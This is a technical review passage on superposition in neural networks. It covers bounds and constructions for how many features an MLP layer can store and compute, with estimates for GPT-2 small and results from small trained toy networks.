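All the counts from random directions allow some combinations of features to fail, as long as they are rare. Garg and colleagues look for the smallest width n that rules out failure altogether. At this width, we can choose feature directions wᵢ and reading directions vᵢ so that, for every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1, every linear reading is within t of the true value. They find that, for a fixed t, a width of order k² log m is enough and a width of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k) is necessary. The lower bound requires m to be larger than 5k³/t². The two bounds differ only by logarithmic factors, so the width needed for a uniform guarantee grows roughly as the square of k.

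The first width is enough because each feature can be read along its own direction, with every overlap kept below t/k. The worst-case error is then k × t/k = t. Directions with random signs achieve such overlaps at a width of about 4k² ln m/t², by the count of nearly perpendicular directions with ε = t/k. For 157,000 features, 20 of them active, and t = 0.5, this is about 77,000 neurons. Polynomial directions need far fewer neurons. With 83 groups of 83 neurons and polynomials of degree at most 2, a layer of 6,889 neurons holds 571,787 directions with overlaps of at most 2/83, so 20 active features can cause an error of at most 0.48. The theorem determines how the width grows, but is only a rough guide to the width needed at a particular size.

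The lower bound is harder to prove because it must also cover designs with almost parallel feature directions and separate reading directions. Garg and colleagues therefore work with the table of all products vᵢ·wⱼ, which shows how strongly each reading responds to each feature.

1. The diagonal entries of the table must be close to 1, since each reading has to respond to its own feature. The rank of the table is at most n.
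2. By Alon's bound, a table with a diagonal close to 1 and tiny entries elsewhere has a high rank. So if n is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features includes a pair in which one feature shifts the other's reading by more than t/k.
3. Draw a graph with the features as points, and connect every such pair. No group of m/(4k + 1) points is free of connections. Turán's theorem, which limits how many connections a graph can have without containing a fully connected group of a given size, then implies that this graph has very many connections.
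4. There are so many that some reading must respond by more than t/k to at least 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign. An input that activates exactly those k features at full strength shifts the reading by more than t, which breaks the guarantee.

The last step assumes that the active features are chosen with knowledge of the directions. If they are chosen at random instead, their contributions have mixed signs and a width proportional to k log m is enough. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* finds the same gap between random and worst-case choices for a readout with a ReLU and a bias. The readout can handle up to about n/log m active features if they are chosen at random, but with random directions and a worst-case choice, it is guaranteed to handle only about √(n/log m).

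For a language model, the typical case seems a better guide than the worst case to how many features a layer holds. Training penalizes errors only on combinations of features that occur in text, and it can move the directions of features that often occur together. The worst case matters more to someone searching for inputs on which the model fails.

### Nonlinear recovery

A readout that considers all the features together can do much better than separate projections. One simple method is to find the feature with the strongest reading, subtract its contribution from the activations, and read again. Each subtraction removes that feature's interference from the remaining readings. The classical method of compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, considers all the features in a single optimization. It picks the set of feature values with the smallest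 sum of absolute values among those that could have produced the observed activations. By the central theorem, which Garg and colleagues cite, this method exactly recovers every combination of k active features if the directions are suitable and the width is of order k log(m/k). Random directions are suitable.

The required width is now proportional to k rather than k², even though the guarantee covers every combination of k features. A width much below this isn't realistic for neurons of limited precision, because the activations have to carry enough information to identify which k of the m features are active. That information is at least the logarithm of the number of possible combinations, which is about k·ln(m/k) when features are rare.

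Elhage and colleagues treat the bound as an upper limit on superposition in their small networks, because these decode with a single linear map followed by a ReLU, which is much weaker than an optimization procedure. With k = pm of the m features active, the required width is proportional to m·p·ln(1/p). A layer of n neurons can therefore hold a number of features at most proportional to n/(p·ln(1/p)). For a given sparsity, this limit grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

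The following table applies the standards to one layer with n = 3,072 and p = 0.001, with the number of active features fixed at k = m/1,000. The last row uses a width of 2k·ln(m/k), which Li and colleagues quote for typical combinations of features with nonnegative values and no other noise.

| Standard | Readout | Active at once | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference variance at most 0.05 | Projection | 157 | 157,000 |
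| Less than one false alarm expected per input | Projection, threshold 0.5 | 37 | 37,000 |
| Almost no errors on random combinations | Projection, best threshold | 55 | 55,000 |
| No errors on any combination | Projection, threshold 0.5, polynomial directions | 13 | at least 13,000 |
| Exact values for typical combinations | Sparse optimization | 222 | 222,000 |

At this sparsity, all the standards give between 4 and 72 features per neuron. The exponential counts appear only when m can grow without making more features active at once.

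Sparse optimization also requires knowing the feature directions, which *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls an unrealistic assumption for someone studying a trained network from outside. Training can build these directions into the weights of the network's later layers, but those layers would still have to carry out the optimization.

### What a single neuron can read

Garg and colleagues show that the nonlinearity of a neuron in an MLP layer doesn't make it more powerful than a linear readout for covering every combination of active features. They consider features that are either on or off, and only require each reading to be above a threshold when its feature is on and below it when the feature is off. The threshold can differ between features. The necessary width is still of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k). Adding a bias and an increasing activation function can't reduce this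 width, because if the output is larger whenever the feature is on, the projection was already larger. GPT-2's GELU is not increasing everywhere, since it dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. But its output is positive exactly when its input is, so the argument still applies to a neuron that signals a feature with a positive output.

This is compatible with the ReLU's large advantage when two opposite features share one dimension. In that case too, a plain projection with a threshold at ½ identifies the active feature whenever only one is active. By setting the other readings to zero, the ReLU helps when thousands of small errors would otherwise add up in later layers, but it can't separate combinations that the projection has already mixed up.

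The theorem doesn't cover a whole MLP layer, because the layer's second matrix combines the outputs of many neurons. Garg and colleagues leave decoders with two layers as an open question. Vompa points to a proof that transformers can carry out iterative sparse recovery over several layers, which would let them use features that can't be read with a single projection. The extent to which language models do this is unknown.

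In GPT-2 small, the next MLP layer reads from the 768-dimensional residual stream. There, the same 157,000 features would have an interference variance of about 0.2 instead of 0.05, even if W_out spread their directions evenly and kept their lengths equal. The next layer also reads the stream along only 3,072 directions, one for each neuron, so it can't pick out 157,000 features individually. Garg and colleagues take this mismatch as a sign that a layer does more than extract individual features from the previous layer.

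## How many features an MLP layer can compute

Besides occupying a direction, a virtual neuron has to compute a new feature from earlier ones and leave it readable for the next layer. The storage counts leave out this computation because they start from feature values that are already in place.

A layer can compute fewer features than it can store, mainly because each new feature depends on particular old ones, and the weights have to encode which. Each added virtual neuron therefore requires new information, whereas storing another feature requires none, because a short rule, such as the polynomial code or a random number generator, can generate a set of nearly perpendicular directions. At a fixed overlap, the number of directions grows exponentially with the width n, but the number of arbitrary new features that a layer can compute grows at most about as fast as n².

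Most of the theory is about one task, computing the AND of two on/off features, which is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can compute it as ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1). But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so computing every AND this way takes 499,500 neurons.

### All pairwise ANDs from 3,072 neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) found in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that far fewer neurons are enough if only a few features are active at once. Their construction has three steps.

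1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features. Each connection has weight 1 and exists with probability q.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. Its output is then the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if none are active. The neuron detects that at least two of its features are active, but not which two.
3. To read the AND of features i and j, average the outputs of all neurons that connect to both.

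A GPT-2 small layer has 3,072 neurons. We use 1,000 features and q = 1/16, and assume for now that the features arrive separately, one per input dimension. Each neuron then connects to about 62 features, and a given pair of features shares about 3,072/256 = 12 neurons. Only about three of the 499,500 pairs should share none.

If both features of a pair are active, each of their common neurons receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, plus 1 for every other active feature in its subset. If only one of them is active, the neuron receives 1 − 1 = 0 plus the same extra terms. The extra terms are the error. They are never negative, so every reading is at least as large as the true AND. On average the readings come to:

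| Active features in the pair | Correct value | Reading, 5 features active in all | Reading, 20 active in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.19 | 2.13 |
| One | 0 | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.04 | 0.53 |

With five active features, the layer computes 163 times as many ANDs as it has neurons, at a moderate error. With twenty active features, the reading for a pair with only one active feature is more than 1. Averaging over more common neurons would make the readings steadier but would not lower these errors, which depend only on q and the number of active features. Lowering q reduces the error, but the layer then needs more neurons to keep twelve in common for each pair. With k active features and n neurons, the error is about k√(12/n), so halving it takes four times as many neurons. Bringing it back to 0.25 with twenty active features takes about 69,000 neurons.

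The number of features m has little effect on the required width. It matters only because more features form more pairs, which makes it more likely that some pair has too few neurons in common. Hänni and colleagues choose q so that this almost never happens. For a fixed number of active features, the width then grows only as log⁸ m/t², where t is the permitted error of a reading. The eighth power still makes the width large at realistic sizes. With t and all constants set to one, the formula gives more neurons than there are pairs until m reaches about 10,000.

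The same idea works for ANDs of three or more features, with a lower bias and denser connections. For three features the bias is −2, and having twelve common neurons requires a q of about 0.16. With five features active, the readout for a triple with two active members is then 0.47 instead of 0. Hänni and colleagues use these larger ANDs to build any shallow circuit of logic gates in a single layer, but the required width grows exponentially with the circuit's depth.

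They require every reading to be within t of the true value. Requiring only that some threshold separate "on" from "off" is not enough for further computation, because the gap between the two can be arbitrarily small. Two features may then each be separable from the activations by a threshold even though no MLP layer can make their AND separable.

### When the inputs overlap too

In a transformer, the MLP layer reads features from the residual stream, where they are already in superposition. A neuron can still connect to a feature by including that feature's direction in its input weights, but it then also picks up interference. If the neuron connects to c features and k are active, the interference has a variance of about ck/n for random directions, where n is now the width of the stream. With 1,000 features in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's stream, c = 62 and k = 5, the standard deviation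 is 0.64, not much smaller than the signal of 1 that the neuron should detect.

Averaging over the common neurons doesn't remove this noise. When exactly one feature of the pair is active, each neuron's input is zero plus noise. The ReLU discards the negative half of the noise, so the outputs have a positive average.

If the stream and the layer have the same width n, q is of order 1/√n, so each neuron connects to about m/√n features. The noise variance is then about mk/n^1.5, which is small only while m is well below n^1.5, so the width must grow at least as fast as m^(2/3). The abstract of Hänni and colleagues gives the m^(2/3) figure, although their theorem for a single layer gives a smaller width of about √m. Both figures omit logarithmic factors.

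### Random layers already make ANDs readable

A layer may be able to do this without any design. Hänni and colleagues prove that the ANDs of all pairs are still readable when the input weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution and all biases are zero. One can read the AND of i and j by adding the outputs of the neurons whose weights for i and j have the same sign and subtracting the outputs of the rest.

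If only feature i is active, the sign of a neuron's weight for j has no effect on its output, so the two groups have the same average output. If both features are active, their contributions reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second. The first group's inputs therefore vary more widely, which raises its average output after the ReLU. The difference between the two averages, suitably scaled, gives the AND. By a rough calculation, the typical error with 3,072 random neurons is 0.25 for five active features and 1 for twenty, about as good as the designed layer.

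The result extends to inputs in superposition. If the feature directions are random, a neuron's responses to the features are also random, so these responses already serve as the random weights. For a fixed number of active features, m can then be any fixed power of n while the error stays of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

A probe, which is a linear readout trained for a chosen property, can succeed on a combination of features that no later layer uses. Its success therefore doesn't show that the model uses the property, although interpretability researchers often conclude from it that the model represents the property. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Marks found that probes on language models could read the XOR of arbitrary pairs of properties. The XOR is 1 when exactly one of the two is active, and it equals f₁ + f₂ − 2·AND, so a probe that can read both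 features and their AND can also read their XOR. They add that a direction may explain a large share of the variance, say 80%, without the model using the concept, and they advise the same caution about features found by sparse autoencoders.

Counting readable combinations therefore greatly overestimates the number of virtual neurons. A virtual neuron should produce a feature that later layers can read and compute with.

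### Error correction between layers

Errors matter more once the output of one layer becomes the input of the next. *Linear-Readout Floors and Threshold Recovery in Computation in Superposition* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) points out that the general guarantee for a random AND layer is weak here. If the incoming readings have an error of t, the outgoing error is only guaranteed to be below about √(kt). With k = 2 active features, all constants set to one and a starting error of 1/√3,072 = 0.018, the guaranteed bound is 0.19 after one layer, 0.62 after two and 1.1 after three. The actual errors may be smaller, but after three layers the bound is too large to be useful.

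For a single on/off feature, two neurons can repair the damage. The function

2·ReLU(x − ¼) − 2·ReLU(x − ¾)

is exactly 0 when x is below ¼ and exactly 1 when x is above ¾, so it erases any error smaller than ¼. But a layer in superposition doesn't have two neurons for each feature. The features have to share the neurons that clean them up, and this sharing causes interference of its own.

Hänni and colleagues construct a shared correction layer that takes m features in superposition and returns them with a smaller error. This works if the incoming error is small enough and m is at most of order n^1.5, up to logarithmic factors. They then alternate AND layers with correction layers, which is enough to run any logic circuit because the output of any two-input gate is a weighted sum of its inputs, their AND and a constant. A network of width about m^(2/3)·k² and depth 2L can emulate a circuit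 with L levels of m gates each, where L may grow as any fixed power of m. The emulation is correct on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which at most k gates are active at every level.

For a fixed k, a layer of width n can therefore compute about n^1.5 gates, or 170,000 for n = 3,072. The factor k² removes most of this gain. With all constants and logarithms set to one, the formula gives 21,000 gates for two active features but only about 1,400 for five, fewer than the layer's 3,072 neurons. So the theorem shows that a wide enough network can run deep circuits entirely in superposition, but it doesn't establish that a layer as wide as GPT-2's gains anything from doing so.

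### Counting the bits in the weights

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) derived an upper limit from how much information the weights must contain. If a fixed architecture can compute any of N different functions, depending on its parameters, then each function needs a different parameter setting. The parameters must therefore have at least N possible settings, and for almost all of the functions, describing the setting takes about log₂ N bits or more.

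Four features, for example, form six pairs. If a layer must be able to output any three of the six ANDs in any order, there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible tasks, so its parameters need at least seven bits to specify one. In general, a list of m′ ANDs of m features takes about m′·log₂(m²/2) bits to specify when m′ is much smaller than the number of pairs. Adler and Shavit state the bound as a constant times m′·log m′.

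This argument does not depend on the activation function or on how the features are laid out, and it holds even if at most two input features are active at once. It also holds if the network may give wrong answers on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. In that case, we can restrict the family to functions that differ from each other on many inputs. The network's outputs must still distinguish these functions, just as a decoder can distinguish the words of an error-correcting code when some letters are wrong. For lists of ANDs, the bound keeps the same form.

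Even a layer that computes no logic and only moves m features to new positions needs about m·log₂ m bits, because its parameters must be able to specify any of the m! possible orders. Most of the parameters are needed to specify the connections, and the nonlinearity adds little to the number required.

If a layer is an n-by-n matrix with a constant number of bits per weight, it holds a number of bits proportional to n² and can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Adler and Shavit describe this as the first limit on computed features that is less than exponential in the number of neurons.

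An MLP layer of GPT-2 small isn't square, so it is better to count its weights directly. The two matrices together have 2 × 768 × 3,072 = 4.7 million. With one bit per weight and all constants set to one, the condition is

m′·log₂ m′ ≤ 4,718,592,

which gives m′ = 262,144, or roughly 260,000 features. That is 85 for each neuron.

This figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because both sides of the condition are uncertain. If the inputs are 157,000 features, each entry in an ordered list of ANDs takes 33.5 bits, and the limit drops to 141,000. But a later layer can adapt to any ordering, so it seems fairer to count unordered lists, which raises the limit to about 280,000. The number of useful bits per weight matters more, since 16 bits would raise the limit for ordered lists from 141,000 to more than two million.

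### A limit for families of tasks

The ceiling applies to a layer that must be able to compute any task in a large family, given suitable weights. It doesn't limit what one specialised layer can do. Shi and colleagues write in their survey that the separation between storing and computing holds for a network able to compute every task in a specified family.

The limit does not apply to some functions, such as the one the random layer computes. If very few features are active at a time, this layer makes the ANDs of all pairs readable, and 157,000 features have 12 billion pairs. We could still regenerate its weights from a short random seed. "All pairs" is a single function with a short description. The information missing from the weights is needed only to select particular ANDs and use them.

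Li and colleagues study the selecting step in an idealised form, in which each AND has its own readout unit with a threshold. They calculate how wide a random code must be for all these units to be correct on a typical input. With the best common threshold, the width is

n = k(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²,

which approaches 2k·ln m when m is very much larger than k. This is the same limit as for reading the features themselves. For 3,072 dimensions and 20 active features, the formula allows about 340,000 features and thus 59 billion ANDs (it is exact only for large k). So a code can be wide enough to support any of these ANDs long before a network has enough neurons to compute them. The calculation assumes 59 billion readout units, and the next MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072.

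The ceiling applies to a family of functions, but a trained language model's weights represent only one, so training could in principle find a very regular function with far more features than the ceiling allows. However, many of the features a language model needs are facts about the world and about usage, such as which surname goes with which first name, and no short rule generates these. Computing them is much like computing an arbitrary list, so the bit count seems a reasonable guide to how many of them a layer can compute.

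### A construction that nearly reaches the limit

Adler and Shavit also give a network that computes any list of m′ ANDs using on the order of √m′·log m′ neurons and a constant number of layers. Their lower bound implies that no network of this kind can reduce the number of neurons by more than a factor of about √(log m′). In its simplest form, where each input feature belongs to only one AND, the construction works as follows.

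1. Give each input feature a random set of neurons as its code. The stored activations are the sum of the codes of the active features.
2. Estimate each feature by averaging over its code. An active feature reads 1 or slightly more, while the others read close to 0.
3. Give each desired AND a random code of its own, and send both of its input features to that code. With a bias of −1, the neurons in the code switch on only if both inputs are active.
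4. Average over each output code, write the result into a fresh random code, and round away the remaining noise.

Carrying out steps 2 and 3 separately would take one number per feature. But the maps from the stored code to the estimates and from the estimates to the output codes are both linear, so we can multiply their matrices in advance. The network then uses only the n-by-n product.

The rounding also avoids the need for two neurons per feature. The codes contain only zeros and ones, so without noise each neuron would hold a whole number. The network can therefore round the neurons instead of the features, and the output is exact if the noise in every neuron is below ¼. The noise per neuron is of order m·log² m/n², so the width has to be about √m·log m. The rounding leaves no error to pass to the next stage, so we can chain any number of stages.

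Step 3 differs from the design of Hänni and colleagues, who assign neurons to each input and find the AND where two sets of neurons meet, which makes every pair available. Adler and Shavit instead assign neurons to each output, so only the ANDs on the list use neurons. The best choice depends on how many outputs an input affects. An input that appears in many ANDs would switch on too many output codes at once, so Adler and Shavit's full algorithm handles inputs that appear in more than m′^(1/4) outputs separately, using input codes. In later work with Alistarh, they found such output codes in small networks trained normally.

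The basic construction allows only a constant number of active features. Extending it to k active features multiplies the number of neurons by a factor of order k·2^k·log m. At k = 20, k·2^k alone is about 21 million. The two bounds therefore nearly match only when very few features are active at once. It remains open how much a layer can compute with dozens of active features, the number that the storage calculations allowed.

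### Is n^1.5 a fundamental limit?

One construction computes n^1.5 features per layer and the other nearly n², a difference of a factor of about √n, or 55 for 3,072 neurons. Borobia and colleagues concluded that the two results don't contradict each other, because the smaller exponent comes from one method of proof.

Their argument compares two error levels in the construction of Hänni and colleagues. An AND layer produces readings with an error of about 1/√n. The correction layer accepts an error of up to about n^(1/4)/√m. (Both leave out logarithms and the number of active features.) The first must not exceed the second:

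1/√n ≤ n^(1/4)/√m, and hence m ≤ n^1.5.

A simple estimate makes the correction layer's tolerance plausible. If each neuron adds up the readings of m/√n features, and each reading has an independent error of size t, the total error is t·√(m/√n). Keeping this below 1 requires t < n^(1/4)/√m.

A better AND layer cannot produce a smaller error, and so allow more features, if later layers must read the features linearly. Borobia and colleagues prove a version of the Welch bound that also covers readouts whose reading directions differ from the feature directions. Even with these readouts, when m is much larger than n, some feature must still shift another's reading by about 1/√n.

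But a network that rounds can tolerate larger errors, as long as the total interference on each feature stays below ½. Random directions meet this condition for far more features than n^1.5. With n = 3,072 and m = n², or 9.4 million features, the bound for random signs implies that a threshold at ½ should give less than one expected false alarm per input for up to 23 active features. With 23 active, the typical linear error is 0.09, several times 1/√n, and rounding removes it.

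Beyond n^1.5 features, two parts of the proof are no longer compatible. Borobia and colleagues show that if a nonlinear correction layer could tolerate errors larger by a factor of n^(γ/2), the same alternating design would reach n^(1.5+γ) features. They haven't built such a layer, and they leave open whether one exists for any γ above zero. The calculation is simple algebra, but it identifies the correction layer's error tolerance as the bottleneck. Adler and Shavit's network is stronger evidence that n^1.5 is not a general limit, because it exceeds that figure at large widths.

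We can't tell from the exponents which design is better at the width of a real layer. If we set the constants in √m′·log₂ m′ to one, the near-quadratic construction computes about 40,000 features with 3,072 neurons, while n^1.5 gives about 170,000. The 170,000 figure also leaves out logarithmic factors of unspecified power, so it could be far too high.

### Whole circuits in superposition

We can also ask how many small circuits, each an MLP with several layers, fit into one large network, since a model probably doesn't compute isolated ANDs. Suppose there are T circuits with d neurons per layer, and at most z of them are active on any input. The large network has n neurons per layer, fewer than the Td per layer that the circuits have in total.

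One way to embed the circuits is to copy each small neuron to several large ones, chosen so that small neurons from different circuits share at most one large neuron. Averaging the copies gives the small neuron's value. If an inactive circuit's activations are all zero, the errors build up as follows.

1. In the first layer, the active circuits leak into the inactive ones. Each active circuit contributes an error variance of about d/n, so an inactive circuit receives about zd/n in total.
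2. In the second layer, this error leaks back. The activations of an inactive circuit are zero, but its weights are still part of the large network and still pass on noise. Each of the T circuits returns a fraction d/n of its error to any given active circuit, which adds a variance of T·(d/n)·(zd/n) = zTd²/n².
3. Every later layer adds the same amount again. After l layers, the error variance in an active circuit is about (l − 1)·zTd²/n².

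These figures assume that a small error in an inactive circuit doesn't switch its neurons on, so errors can only spread through neurons that an active circuit is using. Otherwise, the error would grow by a factor of √(Td/n) in every layer.

The average error therefore limits T to the order of n²/(zd²). Keeping every circuit's error small on every input costs another factor of z, so that, up to logarithms,

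T ≤ n²/(z²d²).

Since a circuit has about d² weights per layer and the large network has n², the circuits together can have at most 1/z² as many weights as the large network. This fits the bit-counting limit, which also grows with the number of weights.

With n = 3,072, circuits of four neurons per layer and five of them active, the formula allows 9.4 million/(25 × 16), or about 23,600 circuits. Without superposition, the layer would have room for 768. But this is the limit at which errors become as large as the signal, with the constants set to one. If we use the average-error formula and require a variance of at most s² = 0.05, the number depends strongly on depth:

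| Layers | Circuits with error variance at most 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5,900 |
| 3 | 2,900 |
| 6 | 1,200 |
| 12 | 540 |

With twelve layers, the network holds fewer circuits than it could if each had its own neurons. Noise from the twelve layers can cancel the whole benefit of superposition if nothing removes it from the active circuits along the way. This problem doesn't appear in a single layer, because the error that comes back through the inactive circuits starts only at the second layer.

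The first published version of this construction miscalculated how errors pass through several layers, and in its design they would have grown too large. The revised version changes the embedding and keeps the main conclusion, that the number of circuits grows in proportion to the number of weights in the large network. A programmed example also showed that if two circuits share neurons in consecutive layers, their errors are correlated and add up faster than the formula predicts, so the construction now reshuffles the assignment of neurons at every layer.

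The number of features a deep model can compute thus depends on whether its layers remove noise from the features in use. Hänni and colleagues mention one weak sign of this in GPT-2 small, where the output changes very little when the activations move a short distance.

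## What small trained networks do

The constructions for storing and computing features show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. We can't check whether it does directly in a language model, because nobody has a list of the model's features. Researchers therefore train small networks on artificial data, where they choose the features and can see how the weights represent each one.

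### Own dimension, shared dimension or none

In the simplest experiment by Elhage and colleagues, a network compresses m feature values into n numbers, with n smaller than m, and then rebuilds them. Each value is 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1. The network adds up the feature directions, reads each feature along its own direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU:

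a = Σ fⱼwⱼ, and f̂ᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·a + bᵢ).

Training adjusts the directions and biases to minimize the average of

L = Σ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)².

The importance Iᵢ is a fixed weight that sets how much errors on feature i count. Directions can have any length, and if a feature's direction shrinks to zero, the network no longer encodes that feature.

One set of networks had 20 features in 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all features were always active, the networks gave the five most important ones a dimension each and did not represent the other fifteen. Networks without the ReLU did this at every level of sparsity. Networks with the ReLU represented more features as p fell, at first in opposite pairs, like the two features that share one number as +1 and −1. The most important features kept their own dimensions longest.

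We can calculate where this change happens for two features and one dimension. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second an importance I of at most 1. If the first gets the whole dimension, the best the network can do for the second is to guess its average, at a cost of I(p/3 − p²/4). If they share the dimension as an opposite pair, errors occur only when both are active. Each reading is then off by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6, so the cost is p²(1 + I)/6. Sharing is cheaper when

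p < 4I/(2 + 5I).

Two equally important features should share if each is active less than 57% of the time. The limit falls to 16% if the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, and to 2% if it is a hundredth as important. An unimportant feature has to be rare to be worth including, because it disturbs the important one whenever both are active. Elhage and colleagues compared similar calculations with trained networks and found an abrupt switch between the arrangements in both.

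### Polygons and fractions of a dimension

A network trained to represent 400 equally important, equally sparse features in 30 dimensions arranged them in small regular shapes. Each shape had its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, so features in different shapes didn't interfere.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
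| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Opposite pairs of feature directions were the most stable arrangement and persisted over a wide range of sparsity. When features are very sparse, most of the loss comes from inputs with a single active feature. On those inputs the ReLU removes negative interference, so only positive overlaps add to the loss, and training pushes the directions apart much as electric charges on a sphere repel each other.

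Doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the networks represented. This agrees with the average-noise formula, in which the number of features grows in proportion to n when p is fixed. None of these networks came near exponential growth, which theory doesn't predict for fixed p.

### Feature capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies its capacity:

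Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)², where the sum includes j = i.

A feature perpendicular to all others has capacity 1. In the pentagon, each feature's squared overlaps with the other four directions add up to 1.5, so its capacity is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5. A feature with no direction has capacity 0.

The capacities of all m features add up to at most n. The Gram matrix, the table of all products wᵢ·wⱼ, has rank at most n, so its rows lie in a subspace of at most n dimensions. Cᵢ is the square of the i-th entry of row i divided by the squared length of the row, which is the squared cosine of the angle between row i and the i-th coordinate axis. The projection of that axis's unit vector onto the subspace makes the smallest angle with the axis of any vector in the subspace, so Cᵢ is at most the squared length of this projection. These squared lengths add up over all m axes to the dimension of the subspace,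 which is at most n.

This limits the total capacity but not the number of features, because the definition allows a feature's capacity to be tiny. If 157,000 evenly spread features share the 3,072 neurons of a GPT-2 small layer, each has a capacity of about 1/51 and the total is still 3,072. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, a feature's capacity is also the share of its variance that its linear reading explains. A nonlinear step can make up for low capacity, as the ReLU does for rare features in opposite pairs, which each have a capacity of only ½.

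To get a limit on m, we need the smallest capacity at which a feature is still usable. For evenly spread features the interference variance is p(1/C − 1), so a tolerance of s² requires

C ≥ 1/(1 + s²/p).

Dividing n by this minimum gives n(1 + s²/p), the same count as before. The capacity sum is therefore a limited total that features share, and sparsity and tolerance determine how much of it each feature requires.

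How does training spend the budget? Scherlis and colleagues show that it is optimal to give a feature more capacity until the next bit reduces the loss no more than it would elsewhere. A feature that is still worth more at capacity 1 gets a dimension to itself, and one that is worth too little even at 0 gets nothing. They work this out for a network whose n neurons each square a weighted sum of the inputs. The network adds up its neurons and tries to match Σ vᵢfᵢ², so it has to compute something instead of just storing values. With independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

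(κ − 1) Σ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)², with the second sum over all i ≠ j.

The first term measures how accurately the network computes each feature's own contribution, and the second is the total squared overlap. The first term's weight depends on κ, the average fourth power of a feature. Sparse features have a large κ because they are mostly zero and occasionally far from it. If the nonzero values are uniformly distributed around zero, κ = 1.8/p.

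Features share dimensions only if κ is above 3, which means p is below 0.6. Those that share then have importance vᵢ between 2λ/(κ − 1) and a threshold λ. At p = 0.01 this range spans a factor of about 90, so a feature can be about 90 times less important than one with its own dimension and still share a dimension.

In these networks, all the sharing features ended up in one large block, each overlapping with many others, rather than in small polygons. This result supports Elhage and colleagues' earlier suspicion that the polygons were partly peculiar to their model.

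### Computing absolute values

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each input. The inputs now range from −1 to 1. Because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a feature that shares no neurons with other features needs two, so 40 neurons are enough for 20 such features.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features of decreasing importance. When inputs were dense, each neuron served one feature. When inputs were sparse enough, features shared neurons, and the network approximated the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features mostly served one feature each, and others served several. Elhage and colleagues couldn't use these results to measure how much extra computation sharing provides, because changing the sparsity changes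 the task, and losses on different tasks aren't comparable.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a network in which two features share a neuron unequally. The neuron computes ReLU(2f₁ − ½f₂). The output for the first feature takes half of the neuron's value, and the output for the second takes twice its value. If only f₂ is active, at −1, the neuron has value ½, so the second output is correctly 1 and the first is wrong by only ¼. If only f₁ is active, at 1, the neuron has value 2, so the first output is correct but the second is 4 instead of 0. A second neuron removes this large error by pushing the second output far below zero, so that the final ReLU turns it into 0.

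### One hundred functions on 50 neurons

Braun and colleagues (2025) introduced a model of "compressed computation" that seemed to be a cleaner test of computation. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) re-examined it. The network has 50 ReLU neurons and 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. Each input has its own random direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and for each input x the network should output x + ReLU(x). The stream already carries x past the neurons, so the neurons only have to add ReLU(x).

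The obvious solution gives 50 of the 100 inputs a neuron each and ignores the other 50. An ignored input has an average loss of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all inputs is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network had a lower loss than this on sparse inputs and responded to all 100 inputs about equally, so it appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to the stream. Its 100 random directions overlap slightly, so reading each input in x back from the stream also returns small amounts of the others. The neurons could reduce the loss by correcting these errors. In effect, their training target was ReLU(x) + Mx, where the "mixing matrix" M contains the unwanted overlaps.

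When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer achieved a loss below 0.0833 on sparse inputs. A network trained with M returned immediately to that loss when they continued training it without M. When they replaced M with random matrices, the loss fell as the standard deviation of the entries increased to about 0.03, then rose.

The advantage disappeared because the network's outputs are weighted sums of 50 neurons, so they always lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of the 100-dimensional output space. If the 100 targets are independent and have equal variance, no such subspace contains more than half of their total variance, whatever the neurons compute. Computing 50 functions exactly and outputting the mean for the others therefore minimizes squared error. Mixing correlates the targets, so some output directions carry more variance than others, and a network can reduce its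 error by fitting the directions with the most variance. This fits the finding that the neurons' directions lay mostly in the subspace of the top 50 directions of the mixing matrix.

Elhage and colleagues also trained with squared error, but the limit doesn't apply to their networks because these apply a ReLU after the readout.

### A different loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the stream, which also removed the mixing. They kept 100 inputs and 50 neurons, with two inputs active on average, and compared loss functions. Trained on squared error, the network learned half the functions and ignored the rest, as expected. Trained on the average fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 functions about equally well. Its fourth-power loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that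 computes 50 functions exactly and ignores the others.

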